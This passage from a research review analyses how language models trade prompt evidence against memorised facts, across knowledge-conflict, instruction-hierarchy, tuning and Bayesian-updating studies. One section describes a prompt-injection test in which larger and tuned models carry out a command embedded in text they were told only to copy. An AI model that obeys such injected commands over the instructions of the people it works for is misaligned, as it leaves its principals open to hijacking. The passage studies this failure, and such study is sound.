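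The bare prompt about capitals comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which gave about 63,000 prompts, and tested Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-2 models up to 1.5 billion. Larger models gave the memorised capital more often. This happened first for the countries that appear most often in Pythia's training text, then for rarer ones as the models grew.

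Yu and colleagues also found an attention head in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia that promotes memorised capitals. The unmodified model gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the context answer 26% of the time. Reversing the sign of that head's contribution raised context answers to 86% and cut memorised ones to 4%. The same change did not work on a broader collection of facts, so the head probably carries geographical knowledge rather than a general preference for memory.

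### Six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. They tested seven models from Pythia, four from GPT-2, eleven from Qwen3 and nine from Mistral's Ministral 3. They measured the trend with size using a rank correlation, which is +1 if every larger model gives the memorised answer more often than every smaller one, and near 0 if size doesn't affect the order.

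| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memorised answers, average of the models | Correlation with parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language of a country | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
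| All | 49,227 | 24% | +0.53 |

But larger models have also memorised more facts. When the prompt leaves out the false statement, recall across the six kinds of fact rises from 13% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia to 53% in the 12-billion one. In the Qwen3 base models it rises from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion, and the best Ministral base model reaches 78%. So the share of memorised answers would rise with size even if every model always kept to the facts it knew.

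The table suggests that a good part of the trend arises because smaller models don't know the facts. The correlation is 0.81 for book authors, none of whom the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could name. It is much lower for capitals and official languages, where every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalls 85% or more, so a false statement usually contradicts a memorised fact. A correlation between 0.4 and 0.5 is therefore a better guide to how size affects the choice between prompt and memory, though it may still be too high because the smallest models probably know fewer capitals too.

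Fouilhé and colleagues also tested recall by comparing the right answer with one wrong answer. Every model preferred the right answer at least half the time on every kind of fact. The researchers interpret this as a stored preference for the truth, but random guessing would also score 50%.

The trend also differs between model families. Averaged over the kinds of fact, the correlation between a model's size and how often it gives the memorised answer is 0.85 in the Qwen3 base models, 0.50 in Pythia and 0.20 in GPT-2. On company headquarters, larger Pythia models give the memorised answer less often (correlation −0.56). Each variant of Ministral 3 comes in only three sizes, so its correlations can take very few values and mean little individually.

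### Copying a name or using the statement

A small model that answers "London" may be using the false statement in the prompt, or may just be repeating a city mentioned there. Fouilhé and colleagues test this in an appendix by changing the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives no reason to answer "London", and comparing the probabilities of "London" and "Warsaw". The table shows how often each Pythia model preferred the city named in the prompt.

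| Parameters | Prompt has "is London" | Prompt has "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model prefers the named city whether the prompt affirms or denies it. The meaning of the statement has no visible effect on its choice, so its 96% preference doesn't show that it defers to the prompt's claim. Adding "not" lowers the 12-billion-parameter model's preference by 42 percentage points. Between those two models, the drop grows with each step in size, except for a tie at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

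This is probably the best evidence in the knowledge-conflict studies for the Bayesian account, because larger models in the same family are both more likely to recall a fact and more sensitive to evidence about it in the prompt. But the test doesn't measure evidence use cleanly. The smallest model is close to 100% either way, so its log-odds could have moved a long way without changing its choice. Fouilhé and colleagues ran it only on Pythia.

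### Opposite trends in the same three models

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, compared facts with computer code, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They counted the answer a model gave without a false statement in the prompt as its prior answer, right or wrong, and then contradicted it. For code, they had the model solve a Python problem, then told it that Python had removed a function or operator used in its solution. In one version they also offered a replacement under a new name. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the prompt.

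| Conflict | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Olympic gold medallists | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Code, function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Code, function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Code, operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

Larger models follow the prompt less on facts but more in code. Bae and colleagues emphasise the trend for facts in their conclusions, but the trend for code appears in all three code tests. One explanation is that a 1-billion-parameter model knows few Olympic results and is unsure even of capitals, but already knows the common Python functions. The prior would then strengthen a lot with size for facts but not much for code, so the trend in code would depend on how the use of evidence changes with size. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better programmers, so they are more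 able to find a different solution when they have to do without a function.

The fact results are less reliable than they look. Each percentage is based on 870 prompts, but these cover only 30 facts, with 29 false answers for each.

How often the 1-billion model followed a false statement also depended on the statement's form. It followed "The capital of X is Y" on 48% of prompts, but the rate was 17% when the statement had the country's president announce that Y is the capital, and 4% when it said that Y had recently become the capital. This is odd, because a careful reader would trust a report of a recent change more than a bare assertion that contradicts common knowledge. The plain form is easy to copy because its words are already in the order the answer needs. This fits the result with "not", and is another reason for caution about small models that appear to follow the prompt.

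### How well known the fact is

If training text fixes the prior, a fact that appears more often there should be harder to override. Yu and colleagues confirmed this for capitals. Most developers don't publish their training text, so Fouilhé and colleagues used a general list of word frequencies instead, and found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia gives the memorised capital for 11% of the prompts about the least mentioned tenth of countries and for 75% of those about the most mentioned tenth.

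The frequency effect is missing from the largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens has seen even rare countries often enough to store their capitals firmly, or that the study's word list doesn't match Qwen3's training text. A simpler explanation for the tuned 14-billion model is that it gives the memorised capital on only about 1% of prompts with this wording, so frequency can make almost no difference. That can't explain the result for the base model of the same size, which gives the memorised capital on 25% of prompts for the rarest countries and 24% for the most common. If Qwen3 does store all capitals firmly, the base model must also give a lot of weight to the false statement, or it would give the memorised capital far more often.

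The popularity of the false answer also matters, but studies have found opposite effects. Longpre and colleagues found that models adopted a false answer more readily if it was a famous person, while Yu and colleagues found that they adopted one less readily if it was a well-known city. This may be because a city like London is strongly associated with being the capital of another country, whereas a famous person could be the answer to many questions.

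The evidence is mixed on whether popularity best predicts how strongly a memorised fact resists the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time were harder to override, and that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested both predictors on 450 questions, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views and changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. Only popularity had an effect. The questions were mostly about films, books and other things that don't change, so each result may hold for the kind of fact it was tested on.

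### More evidence, and text that is not evidence

A single false sentence is weak evidence against a fact that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same false claim. Answers that followed the prompt became more common in all 31 models, with increases of 1 to 57 percentage points and a median of 19.

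The gain was largest in some of the models that had given the context answer least often after the single sentence. Context answers rose from 89% to 95% in the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 40% to 96% in the one with 14 billion. We would expect this pattern if the larger model has a stronger prior and also makes greater use of evidence. With the passage, nearly every model gives the context answer at least 90% of the time. The main exceptions are the Ministral models tuned to follow instructions, which give it between 71% and 76% of the time.

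Some of the gain may not come from evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, context answers in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia rose from 29% to 93%. Text about plant cells is equally probable whether the capital of Poland is Warsaw or London, so a Bayesian reader would ignore it. When the same text came before the false statement, the figure was only 41%. In other families the figure often fell, by as much as 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral 3. Since irrelevant text of the same length doesn't reliably increase context answers, the coherent passage must work through its content in at least some families. The simple account doesn't explain any of these shifts.

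The models also depart from sensible inference when the prompt repeats a claim. Stating the false capital twice raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, although the second statement adds no information. Here Pythia behaves more like the law of Arora and colleagues, which counts every copy, than like a careful reader.

### Wording and instructions

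The wording of the question can matter more than size. Fouilhé and colleagues tested five wordings on the capitals, keeping the false statement the same. The tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters never preferred the memorised capital with the usual "Q:" and "A:", but did so on 95% of prompts when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The gap between the best and worst wordings was 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models and ranged from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 at 12 billion in Pythia.

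The Bayesian account can accommodate this if the wording is evidence about the task. A statement followed by "Q:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the answer should come from the text, whereas "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge. Larger models would then be more sensitive to wording because they make more use of such cues and have more memorised answers to fall back on. But this explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it by predicting the effect of a new wording.

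In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether models follow explicit instructions to use either the prompt or their memory. They used five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They identified questions that a model answered the same way under several phrasings, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

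When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with a passage that agreed, the largest gap of the six models. Conflict made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. So the source that a model is told to ignore, whether the passage or its own knowledge, still affects the answer, even in a highly capable model. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger instructions, which changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage.

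Jeripity Venkata found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 complied much better. When he told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, it followed the false document on only 6% of questions. His documents were single sentences, whereas Sun and colleagues used full passages. Sun and colleagues also took their questions from collections that accept more than one answer, so their models' priors were probably weaker. Either of these differences, or his warning about errors, could explain the gap in results.

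### Why earlier studies disagreed

Jeripity Venkata mainly wanted to explain why some researchers found that models stick to memorised facts while others found that they follow the prompt. By his account, Longpre and colleagues found that 47% of answers ignored the passage, whereas a 2024 study by Jian Xie and others (not the Xie of the hidden-concept theory) found that models followed a well-written false passage about 96% of the time. He thinks that swapping a name in a genuine passage, as Longpre and colleagues did, leaves details that no longer fit, and that models treat those details as a sign that the passage is wrong.

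Fouilhé and colleagues' results with coherent passages support this, since they changed the quality of the evidence and kept the facts the same. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence. His single figure for Longpre and colleagues also hides how widely their results varied with model size. Their models had been fine-tuned on many of the questions, which would also make them more likely to give memorised answers.

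He then separates three situations: the model sees one false document, the model answers before it sees the document, or the instruction says which source to use. He tested five chat models from different companies. With one document and no earlier answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false document on 99.1% of questions and GPT-5.5 on 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question in the previous turn, those figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

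The popularity of a fact affected answers mainly when the model had already answered the question. With one document and no earlier answer, four of the five models followed the document at least 94% of the time, whether the fact was obscure or famous. After an earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 85% of questions about obscure subjects and 54% of those about famous ones. The same competition between the prior and the evidence in the prompt can produce both results, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that different factors govern the two situations. The model's earlier answer is part of the prompt, so it counts as evidence for the prior answer and moves the log-odds back towards zero. A difference in the prior changes the answer only when the log-odds are near zero. With a single document, the log-odds probably favoured the context answer by so much that even a strong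 prior made no difference.

Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their "prior answers" were wrong and presumably weakly held. In a related test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong beforehand and 57% of those it had got right.

### What is left of the size trend

Capitals allow the fairest comparison across model sizes, because most of the models know them. The table gives the share of prompts where each model produced the memorised capital after a single false sentence, averaged over the ten bands of country frequency that Fouilhé and colleagues report.

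| Family | Memorised capital, by parameter count |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million: 5%; 355 million: 7%; 774 million: 13%; 1.5 billion: 31% |
| Pythia | 160 million: 3%; 410 million: 10%; 1 billion: 15%; 1.4 billion: 39%; 2.8 billion: 64%; 6.9 billion: 34%; 12 billion: 44% |
| Qwen3, base | 0.6 billion: 14%; 1.7 billion: 13%; 4 billion: 21%; 8 billion: 23%; 14 billion: 28% |
| Qwen3, tuned | 0.6 billion: 3%; 1.7 billion: 4%; 4 billion: 12%; 8 billion: 29%; 14 billion: 1%; 32 billion: 12% |
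| Ministral 3, base | 3 billion: 30%; 8 billion: 43%; 14 billion: 67% |
| Ministral 3, Instruct | 3 billion: 87%; 8 billion: 88%; 14 billion: 89% |
| Ministral 3, Reasoning | 3 billion: 8%; 8 billion: 30%; 14 billion: 60% |

Among base models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, which have memorised nearly all the capitals, larger Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models give the memorised capital more often. In Pythia, the share of memorised answers peaks at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size that Yu and colleagues tested, and is much lower in the two larger models. The trend doesn't hold between families. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gives the memorised capital less often than the 1.4-billion Pythia, although it has ten times the parameters and about 1,200 times the training compute.

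Tuning after pretraining also changes how often models give the memorised answer, but not always in the same direction. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5 in the Ministral Reasoning models, and raised it by 21 in the Ministral Instruct models. For questions about who wrote a book, tuning lowered the share by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 62 in the Ministral Instruct model of the same size. The Instruct models show almost no size trend on capitals, because all three nearly always give the memorised answer. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format that tuned models expect, and cut each answer off after ten tokens, which leaves a reasoning model no space to reason. These figures may therefore not reflect how the tuned models behave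 in ordinary use.

Larger models rely more on memorised facts only under narrow conditions. Given one short false statement and a neutral question, a larger base model usually gives the memorised answer more often than a smaller one from the same family, at least up to 14 billion parameters. On harder facts, much of this trend arises because small models don't know the answer. The trend nearly disappears when a coherent passage replaces the short statement. It also doesn't extend to the largest chat models. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence on 98.7% of the questions about the best-known subjects.

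## What happens when instructions compete, and what does instruction tuning change?

When a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, the prompt favours one answer and training favours the other. A prompt can also contradict itself. In ordinary use, a developer's instructions often come before text from a user, a web page or an email, and that text may contain conflicting instructions. Both sides of the conflict are then evidence in the prompt, so relying more on the prompt doesn't guarantee a better answer.

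### The Prompt Injection task

Prompt Injection is the fourth task that McKenzie and colleagues attributed to a strong prior. Each of its 1,000 prompts tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, and gives several worked examples. The final sentence is a command, which the model should copy or capitalise rather than obey. The crowd workers agreed with this answer on every item they checked.

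Unlike the other winning tasks, this one is scored only by the loss on the correct continuation. The smallest models have a high loss, which falls until training compute reaches about 10²¹ operations and then rises in every model family. Performance therefore follows an inverted U, except in families whose smallest model already exceeds that compute, which show only the decline. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't do the copying, somewhat larger ones learn it from the examples, and still larger ones begin to carry out the command.

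The loss can't confirm the last step, because it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. If the probability of the right continuation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.15 to 0.74 (with base-2 logarithms), but copying is still the most likely output. The explanation is plausible because the highest losses among large models occur in two fine-tuned families, OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models and the Anthropic models trained on human preferences, and both kinds of tuning encourage models to do what they are asked. A direct test would count how many complete outputs copy the command, how many carry it out and how many do neither.

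### Both instructions are in the prompt

The strong-prior hypothesis, that larger models fail because they rely less on the prompt, doesn't describe this task. Nothing in the prompt contradicts a memorised phrase or fact, and a model that carries out the command is relying on the wrong part of the prompt.

The odds form makes the difference clear. Let a be the prior log-odds of copying against obeying, e₁ the support for copying from the opening instructions, e₂ the support for obeying from the embedded command, and s the strength with which the model uses evidence of either kind:

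$$\text{log-odds of copying} = a + s\,(e_1 - e_2)$$

If a is 0, e₁ is 2 and e₂ is 3, the odds against copying are 2:1 when s is 1 and 8:1 when s is 3 (again in base 2). The model that uses the prompt more does worse because it gives the command too much weight to begin with. Better inference would mean a smaller e₂. Because the opening instructions include a warning that the sentences may contain commands, a command there is unsurprising if the user wants a copy. The likelihood ratio should then be close to 1, and e₂ close to 0.

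The worked examples don't help the model distinguish "copy the sentence" from "copy the sentence unless it is a command", because none of them contains a command and both rules give the same outputs. Similarly, correctly spelled examples don't teach exact copying in Resisting Correction. However, McKenzie and colleagues found that adding examples improved the trend with size. This makes sense if the extra examples came from other items of the task, because those would show commands being copied.

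The label "strong prior" could still fit if training gives models a habit of obeying the latest command, and this habit grows with size. That would make *a* more negative, and nobody has measured *a* and *e*₂ separately. But such a habit would make larger models depend more on what the prompt contains, which is the opposite of the mechanism that McKenzie and colleagues propose.

### Does size help a model choose between instructions?

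*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both. They put one formatting requirement, such as replying in French, in the system message, which developers use to set a chat model's behaviour. They put an incompatible one, such as replying in English, in the user's message. The system message was supposed to take priority. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of requirements, each pair in both orders. The table shows how often, in percent, four of their six models met the requirement. The first three results columns cover the simple prompts, and the last averages the conflict results over simple and longer prompts.

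| Model | One requirement, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with priority stated | Average in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

The larger model of each pair is better at following a single requirement but hardly better when requirements conflict, and GPT-4o has a lower average than GPT-4o mini. (OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, though GPT-4o is presumably the larger.) When the system message said that the model must always follow its requirement, the larger models gained 17 points and the smaller ones 4 and 7. This suggests that larger models make more use of evidence in the prompt, although the two Llama models gained about the same on the longer prompts.

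Geng and colleagues also put both requirements in the user's message, with no priority between them, and found that models strongly favour some requirements. These preferences act as a prior, and they persist when the system message asks for the opposite. Irrelevant features of the wording also affect which instruction models follow. In *IHEval* (2025), models followed the higher-priority instruction more often when it was worded more strictly than the competing one, and less often when the competing one was stricter. Strict wording is evidence of how much somebody cares about a requirement, but not of whose requirement comes first.

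Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, best measure the effect of priority alone. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements and calculated how much more often a model follows a requirement when it is in the system message than when both requirements are in the user's message. A positive difference means the model treats the system message as having authority. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the difference was −0.03 for the smallest model tested, E2B, +0.19 for E4B and +0.45 for the 31-billion-parameter model.

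Size alone can't explain the other results. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, nearly as large as the biggest Gemma 4 model, had a difference of only +0.02. Its prompt format has no separate system role and merges the system text into the user's message, so the model receives little evidence of which instruction has priority. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B had negative differences, between −0.15 and −0.29, so they followed a requirement less often when it came from the system message. All eight models met single requirements at least 94% of the time, so inability to meet the requirements doesn't explain their failures in conflicts.

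### Instructions that go against a habitual answer

Conflicts between an instruction and a habit are closer to the original strong-prior tasks. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to answer familiar questions in unusual ways. The models had to pick a wrong option, name the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the ordinary answer anyway, counting only questions it answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

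| Questions | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest models answer as usual and the largest mostly do as asked, although the largest also know more of the ordinary answers. The results count only questions that a model can answer, which removes the problem that made small models hard to interpret in the tests of memorised facts. A model that chose at random would still give the ordinary answer 25% of the time on four-option questions and 50% of the time on film reviews, so the 9-billion-parameter model's scores on reading comprehension and film reviews are no better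 than guessing. Only the largest model clearly follows the instruction on both.

Results for the mid-sized models depend heavily on wording. On sentences about finance, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer an average of 57% of the time across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the wordings must have produced nearly opposite results. A model with log-odds near zero would behave this way.

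MultiArith is the exception, since the 27-billion-parameter model reverts to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion one. The smallest models' results there mean little, because the 0.8-billion-parameter model solved only 8.7% of the 180 problems, or about 16. But the largest model solved 97%, so its 17.7% is a real failure. The cause may be a stronger tendency to give the ordinary answer, or the requirement to reply with only the final number, which left no room to write the answer down before doubling it.

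*Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of requests that conflict with the conventions of fine-tuning data, such as asking for code without comments or deliberately wrong answers. On its English questions, the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 30.4 and the one with 235 billion scored 40.3. The versions that reason before they answer scored 49.2 and 54.2, respectively. Switching to the reasoning version therefore raised scores more than an almost eightfold increase in parameters did, and it halved the gap between the two sizes. The paper attributes the failures to habits from fine-tuning, but it doesn't compare tuned models with their base versions, so some of the habits may come from pretraining.

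All these models were instruction-tuned, unlike most of the models in the Inverse Scaling Prize. The Qwen models' improvement with size can't be compared directly with the decline on Redefine, because the tuning, training text and kind of request all differ.

### Flan-PaLM and its base models

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, which reported the main flipped-label results, also compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at three sizes. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, especially at smaller sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM at the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The prior favours neither assignment of arbitrary labels, so the gain comes from better use of the evidence in the prompt.

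With flipped labels, the result was the opposite. PaLM's accuracy against the true labels could fall well below chance, but no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy did, even when every label was flipped. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning either adds prior knowledge or makes models rely more on the knowledge they already have.

If evidence use rose, the prior must have strengthened by more than enough to make up for it. Suppose that each flipped exemplar moves the log-odds as far as an arbitrary-label exemplar does. With 32 exemplars, the tuned model can flip less readily only if

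$$a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{tuned}} > 32\,(b_{\text{tuned}} - b_{\text{base}})$$

where a is the prior log-odds of the flipped task and b is the evidence from one exemplar. If tuning raised b from 0.2 to 0.3 in natural-log units, a would have to fall by more than 3.2, which makes the prior odds against flipping about 25 times as long. A change of that size is conceivable, because instruction-tuning data presumably contain a great many correctly labelled examples and hardly any flipped ones.

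The supposition may be wrong, though. A tuned model may treat labels that contradict their usual meanings as mistakes and give them less weight. Tuning would then have made the model rely less on flipped labels as evidence and more on arbitrary ones. Testing longer prompts could help distinguish these explanations, since a strong prior delays the switch by a fixed number of exemplars, whereas a model that discounts every flipped exemplar would also switch more gradually. Tuning also doesn't always prevent flipping. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels more closely than PaLM did, but its base model is unknown, so we can't tell what effect tuning had.

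The tuned GPT-3 and Anthropic models that did worst on Prompt Injection also got worse more steeply with size on Resisting Correction. They obeyed commands too readily in the first task, but were too reluctant to copy errors when instructed to in the second. Tuning could cause both problems by giving commands more weight in general and, separately, strengthening the prior towards well-written text. But McKenzie and colleagues gave the Anthropic chat models plain text instead of the dialogue format they were trained on, which may have weakened the evidence by making the instruction to copy harder to recognise as a request.

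### Training on arbitrary labels

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore what instruction tuning had removed. (This is not the Wei who tested PaLM on the prize tasks.) They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions, replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters, and trained Flan-PaLM further on the result. A model can do well on such prompts only by learning from the exemplars what the labels mean. They tested the model on 11 other datasets, using four exemplars per class. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training; guessing would score 42.4.

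| Model | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Ordinary labels only | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning improved performance on arbitrary labels at all three sizes, so it made the models use evidence more. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost 6 to 7 points with ordinary labels, which suggests that the training weakened its prior as well. The larger models lost nothing there, but their priors may also have weakened, because a weaker prior can go unnoticed when the exemplars favour the same answer. Asking for labels without any exemplars would test this.

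Symbol tuning raised the rate at which models followed flipped labels by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest, although the training included no flipped labels. On average, the tuned models still followed the flip no better than chance, which was about as well as base PaLM or slightly better. The two-class prompts contained only eight exemplars, and the Bayesian account predicts that the models would beat chance with longer prompts.

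Wei and colleagues also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction-tuning data for the two smaller sizes. A mixture with 16% symbol data gave most of the improvement on arbitrary labels, but the models kept getting better at following flipped labels as the share rose. This may mean that a small amount of symbol tuning is enough to teach a model to use exemplars, while its preference for ordinary label meanings weakens in proportion to how much of the training contradicts it.

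### Newer tuned models

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their tasks require a model to adapt to new information in the prompt, for instance by using a person's earlier survey answers to predict their answer to another question. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary benchmarks, where examples mainly help a model recognise a familiar task, tuning lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

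Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create very strong priors, and their results also point to overconfidence. On one set of survey questions, tuning raised the Gemma model's average loss from 1.50 to 4.10 but lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave the right answer far too little probability. A stronger prior could cause this, and so could drawing too firm a conclusion from each earlier answer. Telling the two apart requires the model's probabilities before and after it sees the examples.

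Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, came closer to separating them by controlling the tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models towards one side of a difference in values, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with one option for each side. At successive points in training, they asked each model for its own choice, then told it to answer according to one side or the other. The models' own choices soon favoured the trained side almost every time, even on topics absent from training, which is a change in the prior. As training continued, the models increasingly chose the trained side whichever side they were told to take.

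A strong enough prior would produce that failure even if the models used evidence as well as before. Dierking and colleagues therefore also asked the models which option expressed a given value, without asking them to choose it. The models failed this test on most of the questions where they had ignored the instruction. Training them only to identify the options restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left their own choices mostly unchanged. So part of the damage was to the models' use of the instruction, and training could repair that part without reversing the change in the prior.

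The identification test shows the same two options as the training questions, so a model with a strong habit of choosing the individualist option might choose it whatever the question, and fail even if it understood the difference. Some models that had stopped choosing the opposing option could still argue for that side in their own words, which suggests that habit explains some of the failures. Further training also weakened their ability to argue for that side.

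## Do models update as Bayes' rule requires, and does this improve with size?

Most of the experiments on proverbs, labels and facts count answers, which cannot show whether a prompt moved the log-odds as far as Bayes' rule requires. Checking that means measuring, in the same model, the odds before the evidence, the odds after it, and the likelihood ratio that should connect the two.

### Three readings from one model

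In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the prior, posterior and likelihood in base models, taking each reading from a separate run. One item concerns a person's favourite novelist, and its prompt opens with a line of conversation about literature. For the prior, the prompt continues "My favourite author is", and they read off the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". For the posterior, they put "I prefer reading social observers" before that phrase and read off the probabilities of the same two names. For the likelihood, the prompt names the favourite author first, and they read off the probability of "social observers" after "I prefer reading".

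GPT-4o wrote the items in ten categories that the researchers had chosen. Each category has at least five options (such as novelists), 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Comparing the options in pairs gives 6,460 cases. With x for the evidence and c₁ and c₂ for the two options, each case yields two numbers:

$$\text{expected update} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \text{observed update} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

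Bayes' rule requires them to be equal. The number of cases overstates the amount of data, because five options give ten pairs but only four independent comparisons.

The test measures whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether it is accurate about the world. A model that associated Shakespeare with spaceships would pass if the association were equally strong whether the author or the preference came first. People may mention one author more often in one order than in the other, so an accurate model of ordinary text could fail the test to some extent.

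### The direction and the size of updates

Imran and colleagues call the correlation between expected and observed updates the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They also fit a straight line to the observed updates as a function of the expected ones. The slope of that line, the update gradient, is 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

A model can score perfectly on either correlation or gradient and poorly on the other. Suppose three pieces of evidence call for updates of +2, −1 and +3. A model that moves by +0.8, −0.4 and +1.2 has a correlation of 1 and a gradient of 0.4, because it ranks the evidence correctly but makes only 40% of each update. A model that moves by −2, 0 and +6 has a gradient of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Its updates are the right size on average, but the first goes in the wrong direction.

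For each family, the table compares the smallest and largest models for which the paper gives figures. The last column is the gradient divided by the correlation. For an ordinary least-squares line, this equals the spread of the observed updates divided by the spread of the expected ones.

| Family and parameters (billions) | Correlation | Update gradient | Updates in the right direction (%) | Relative spread |
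|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4 → 67.9 | 0.74 → 0.55 |
| Pythia, 0.21 → 12 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7 → 73.7 | 0.67 → 0.58 |
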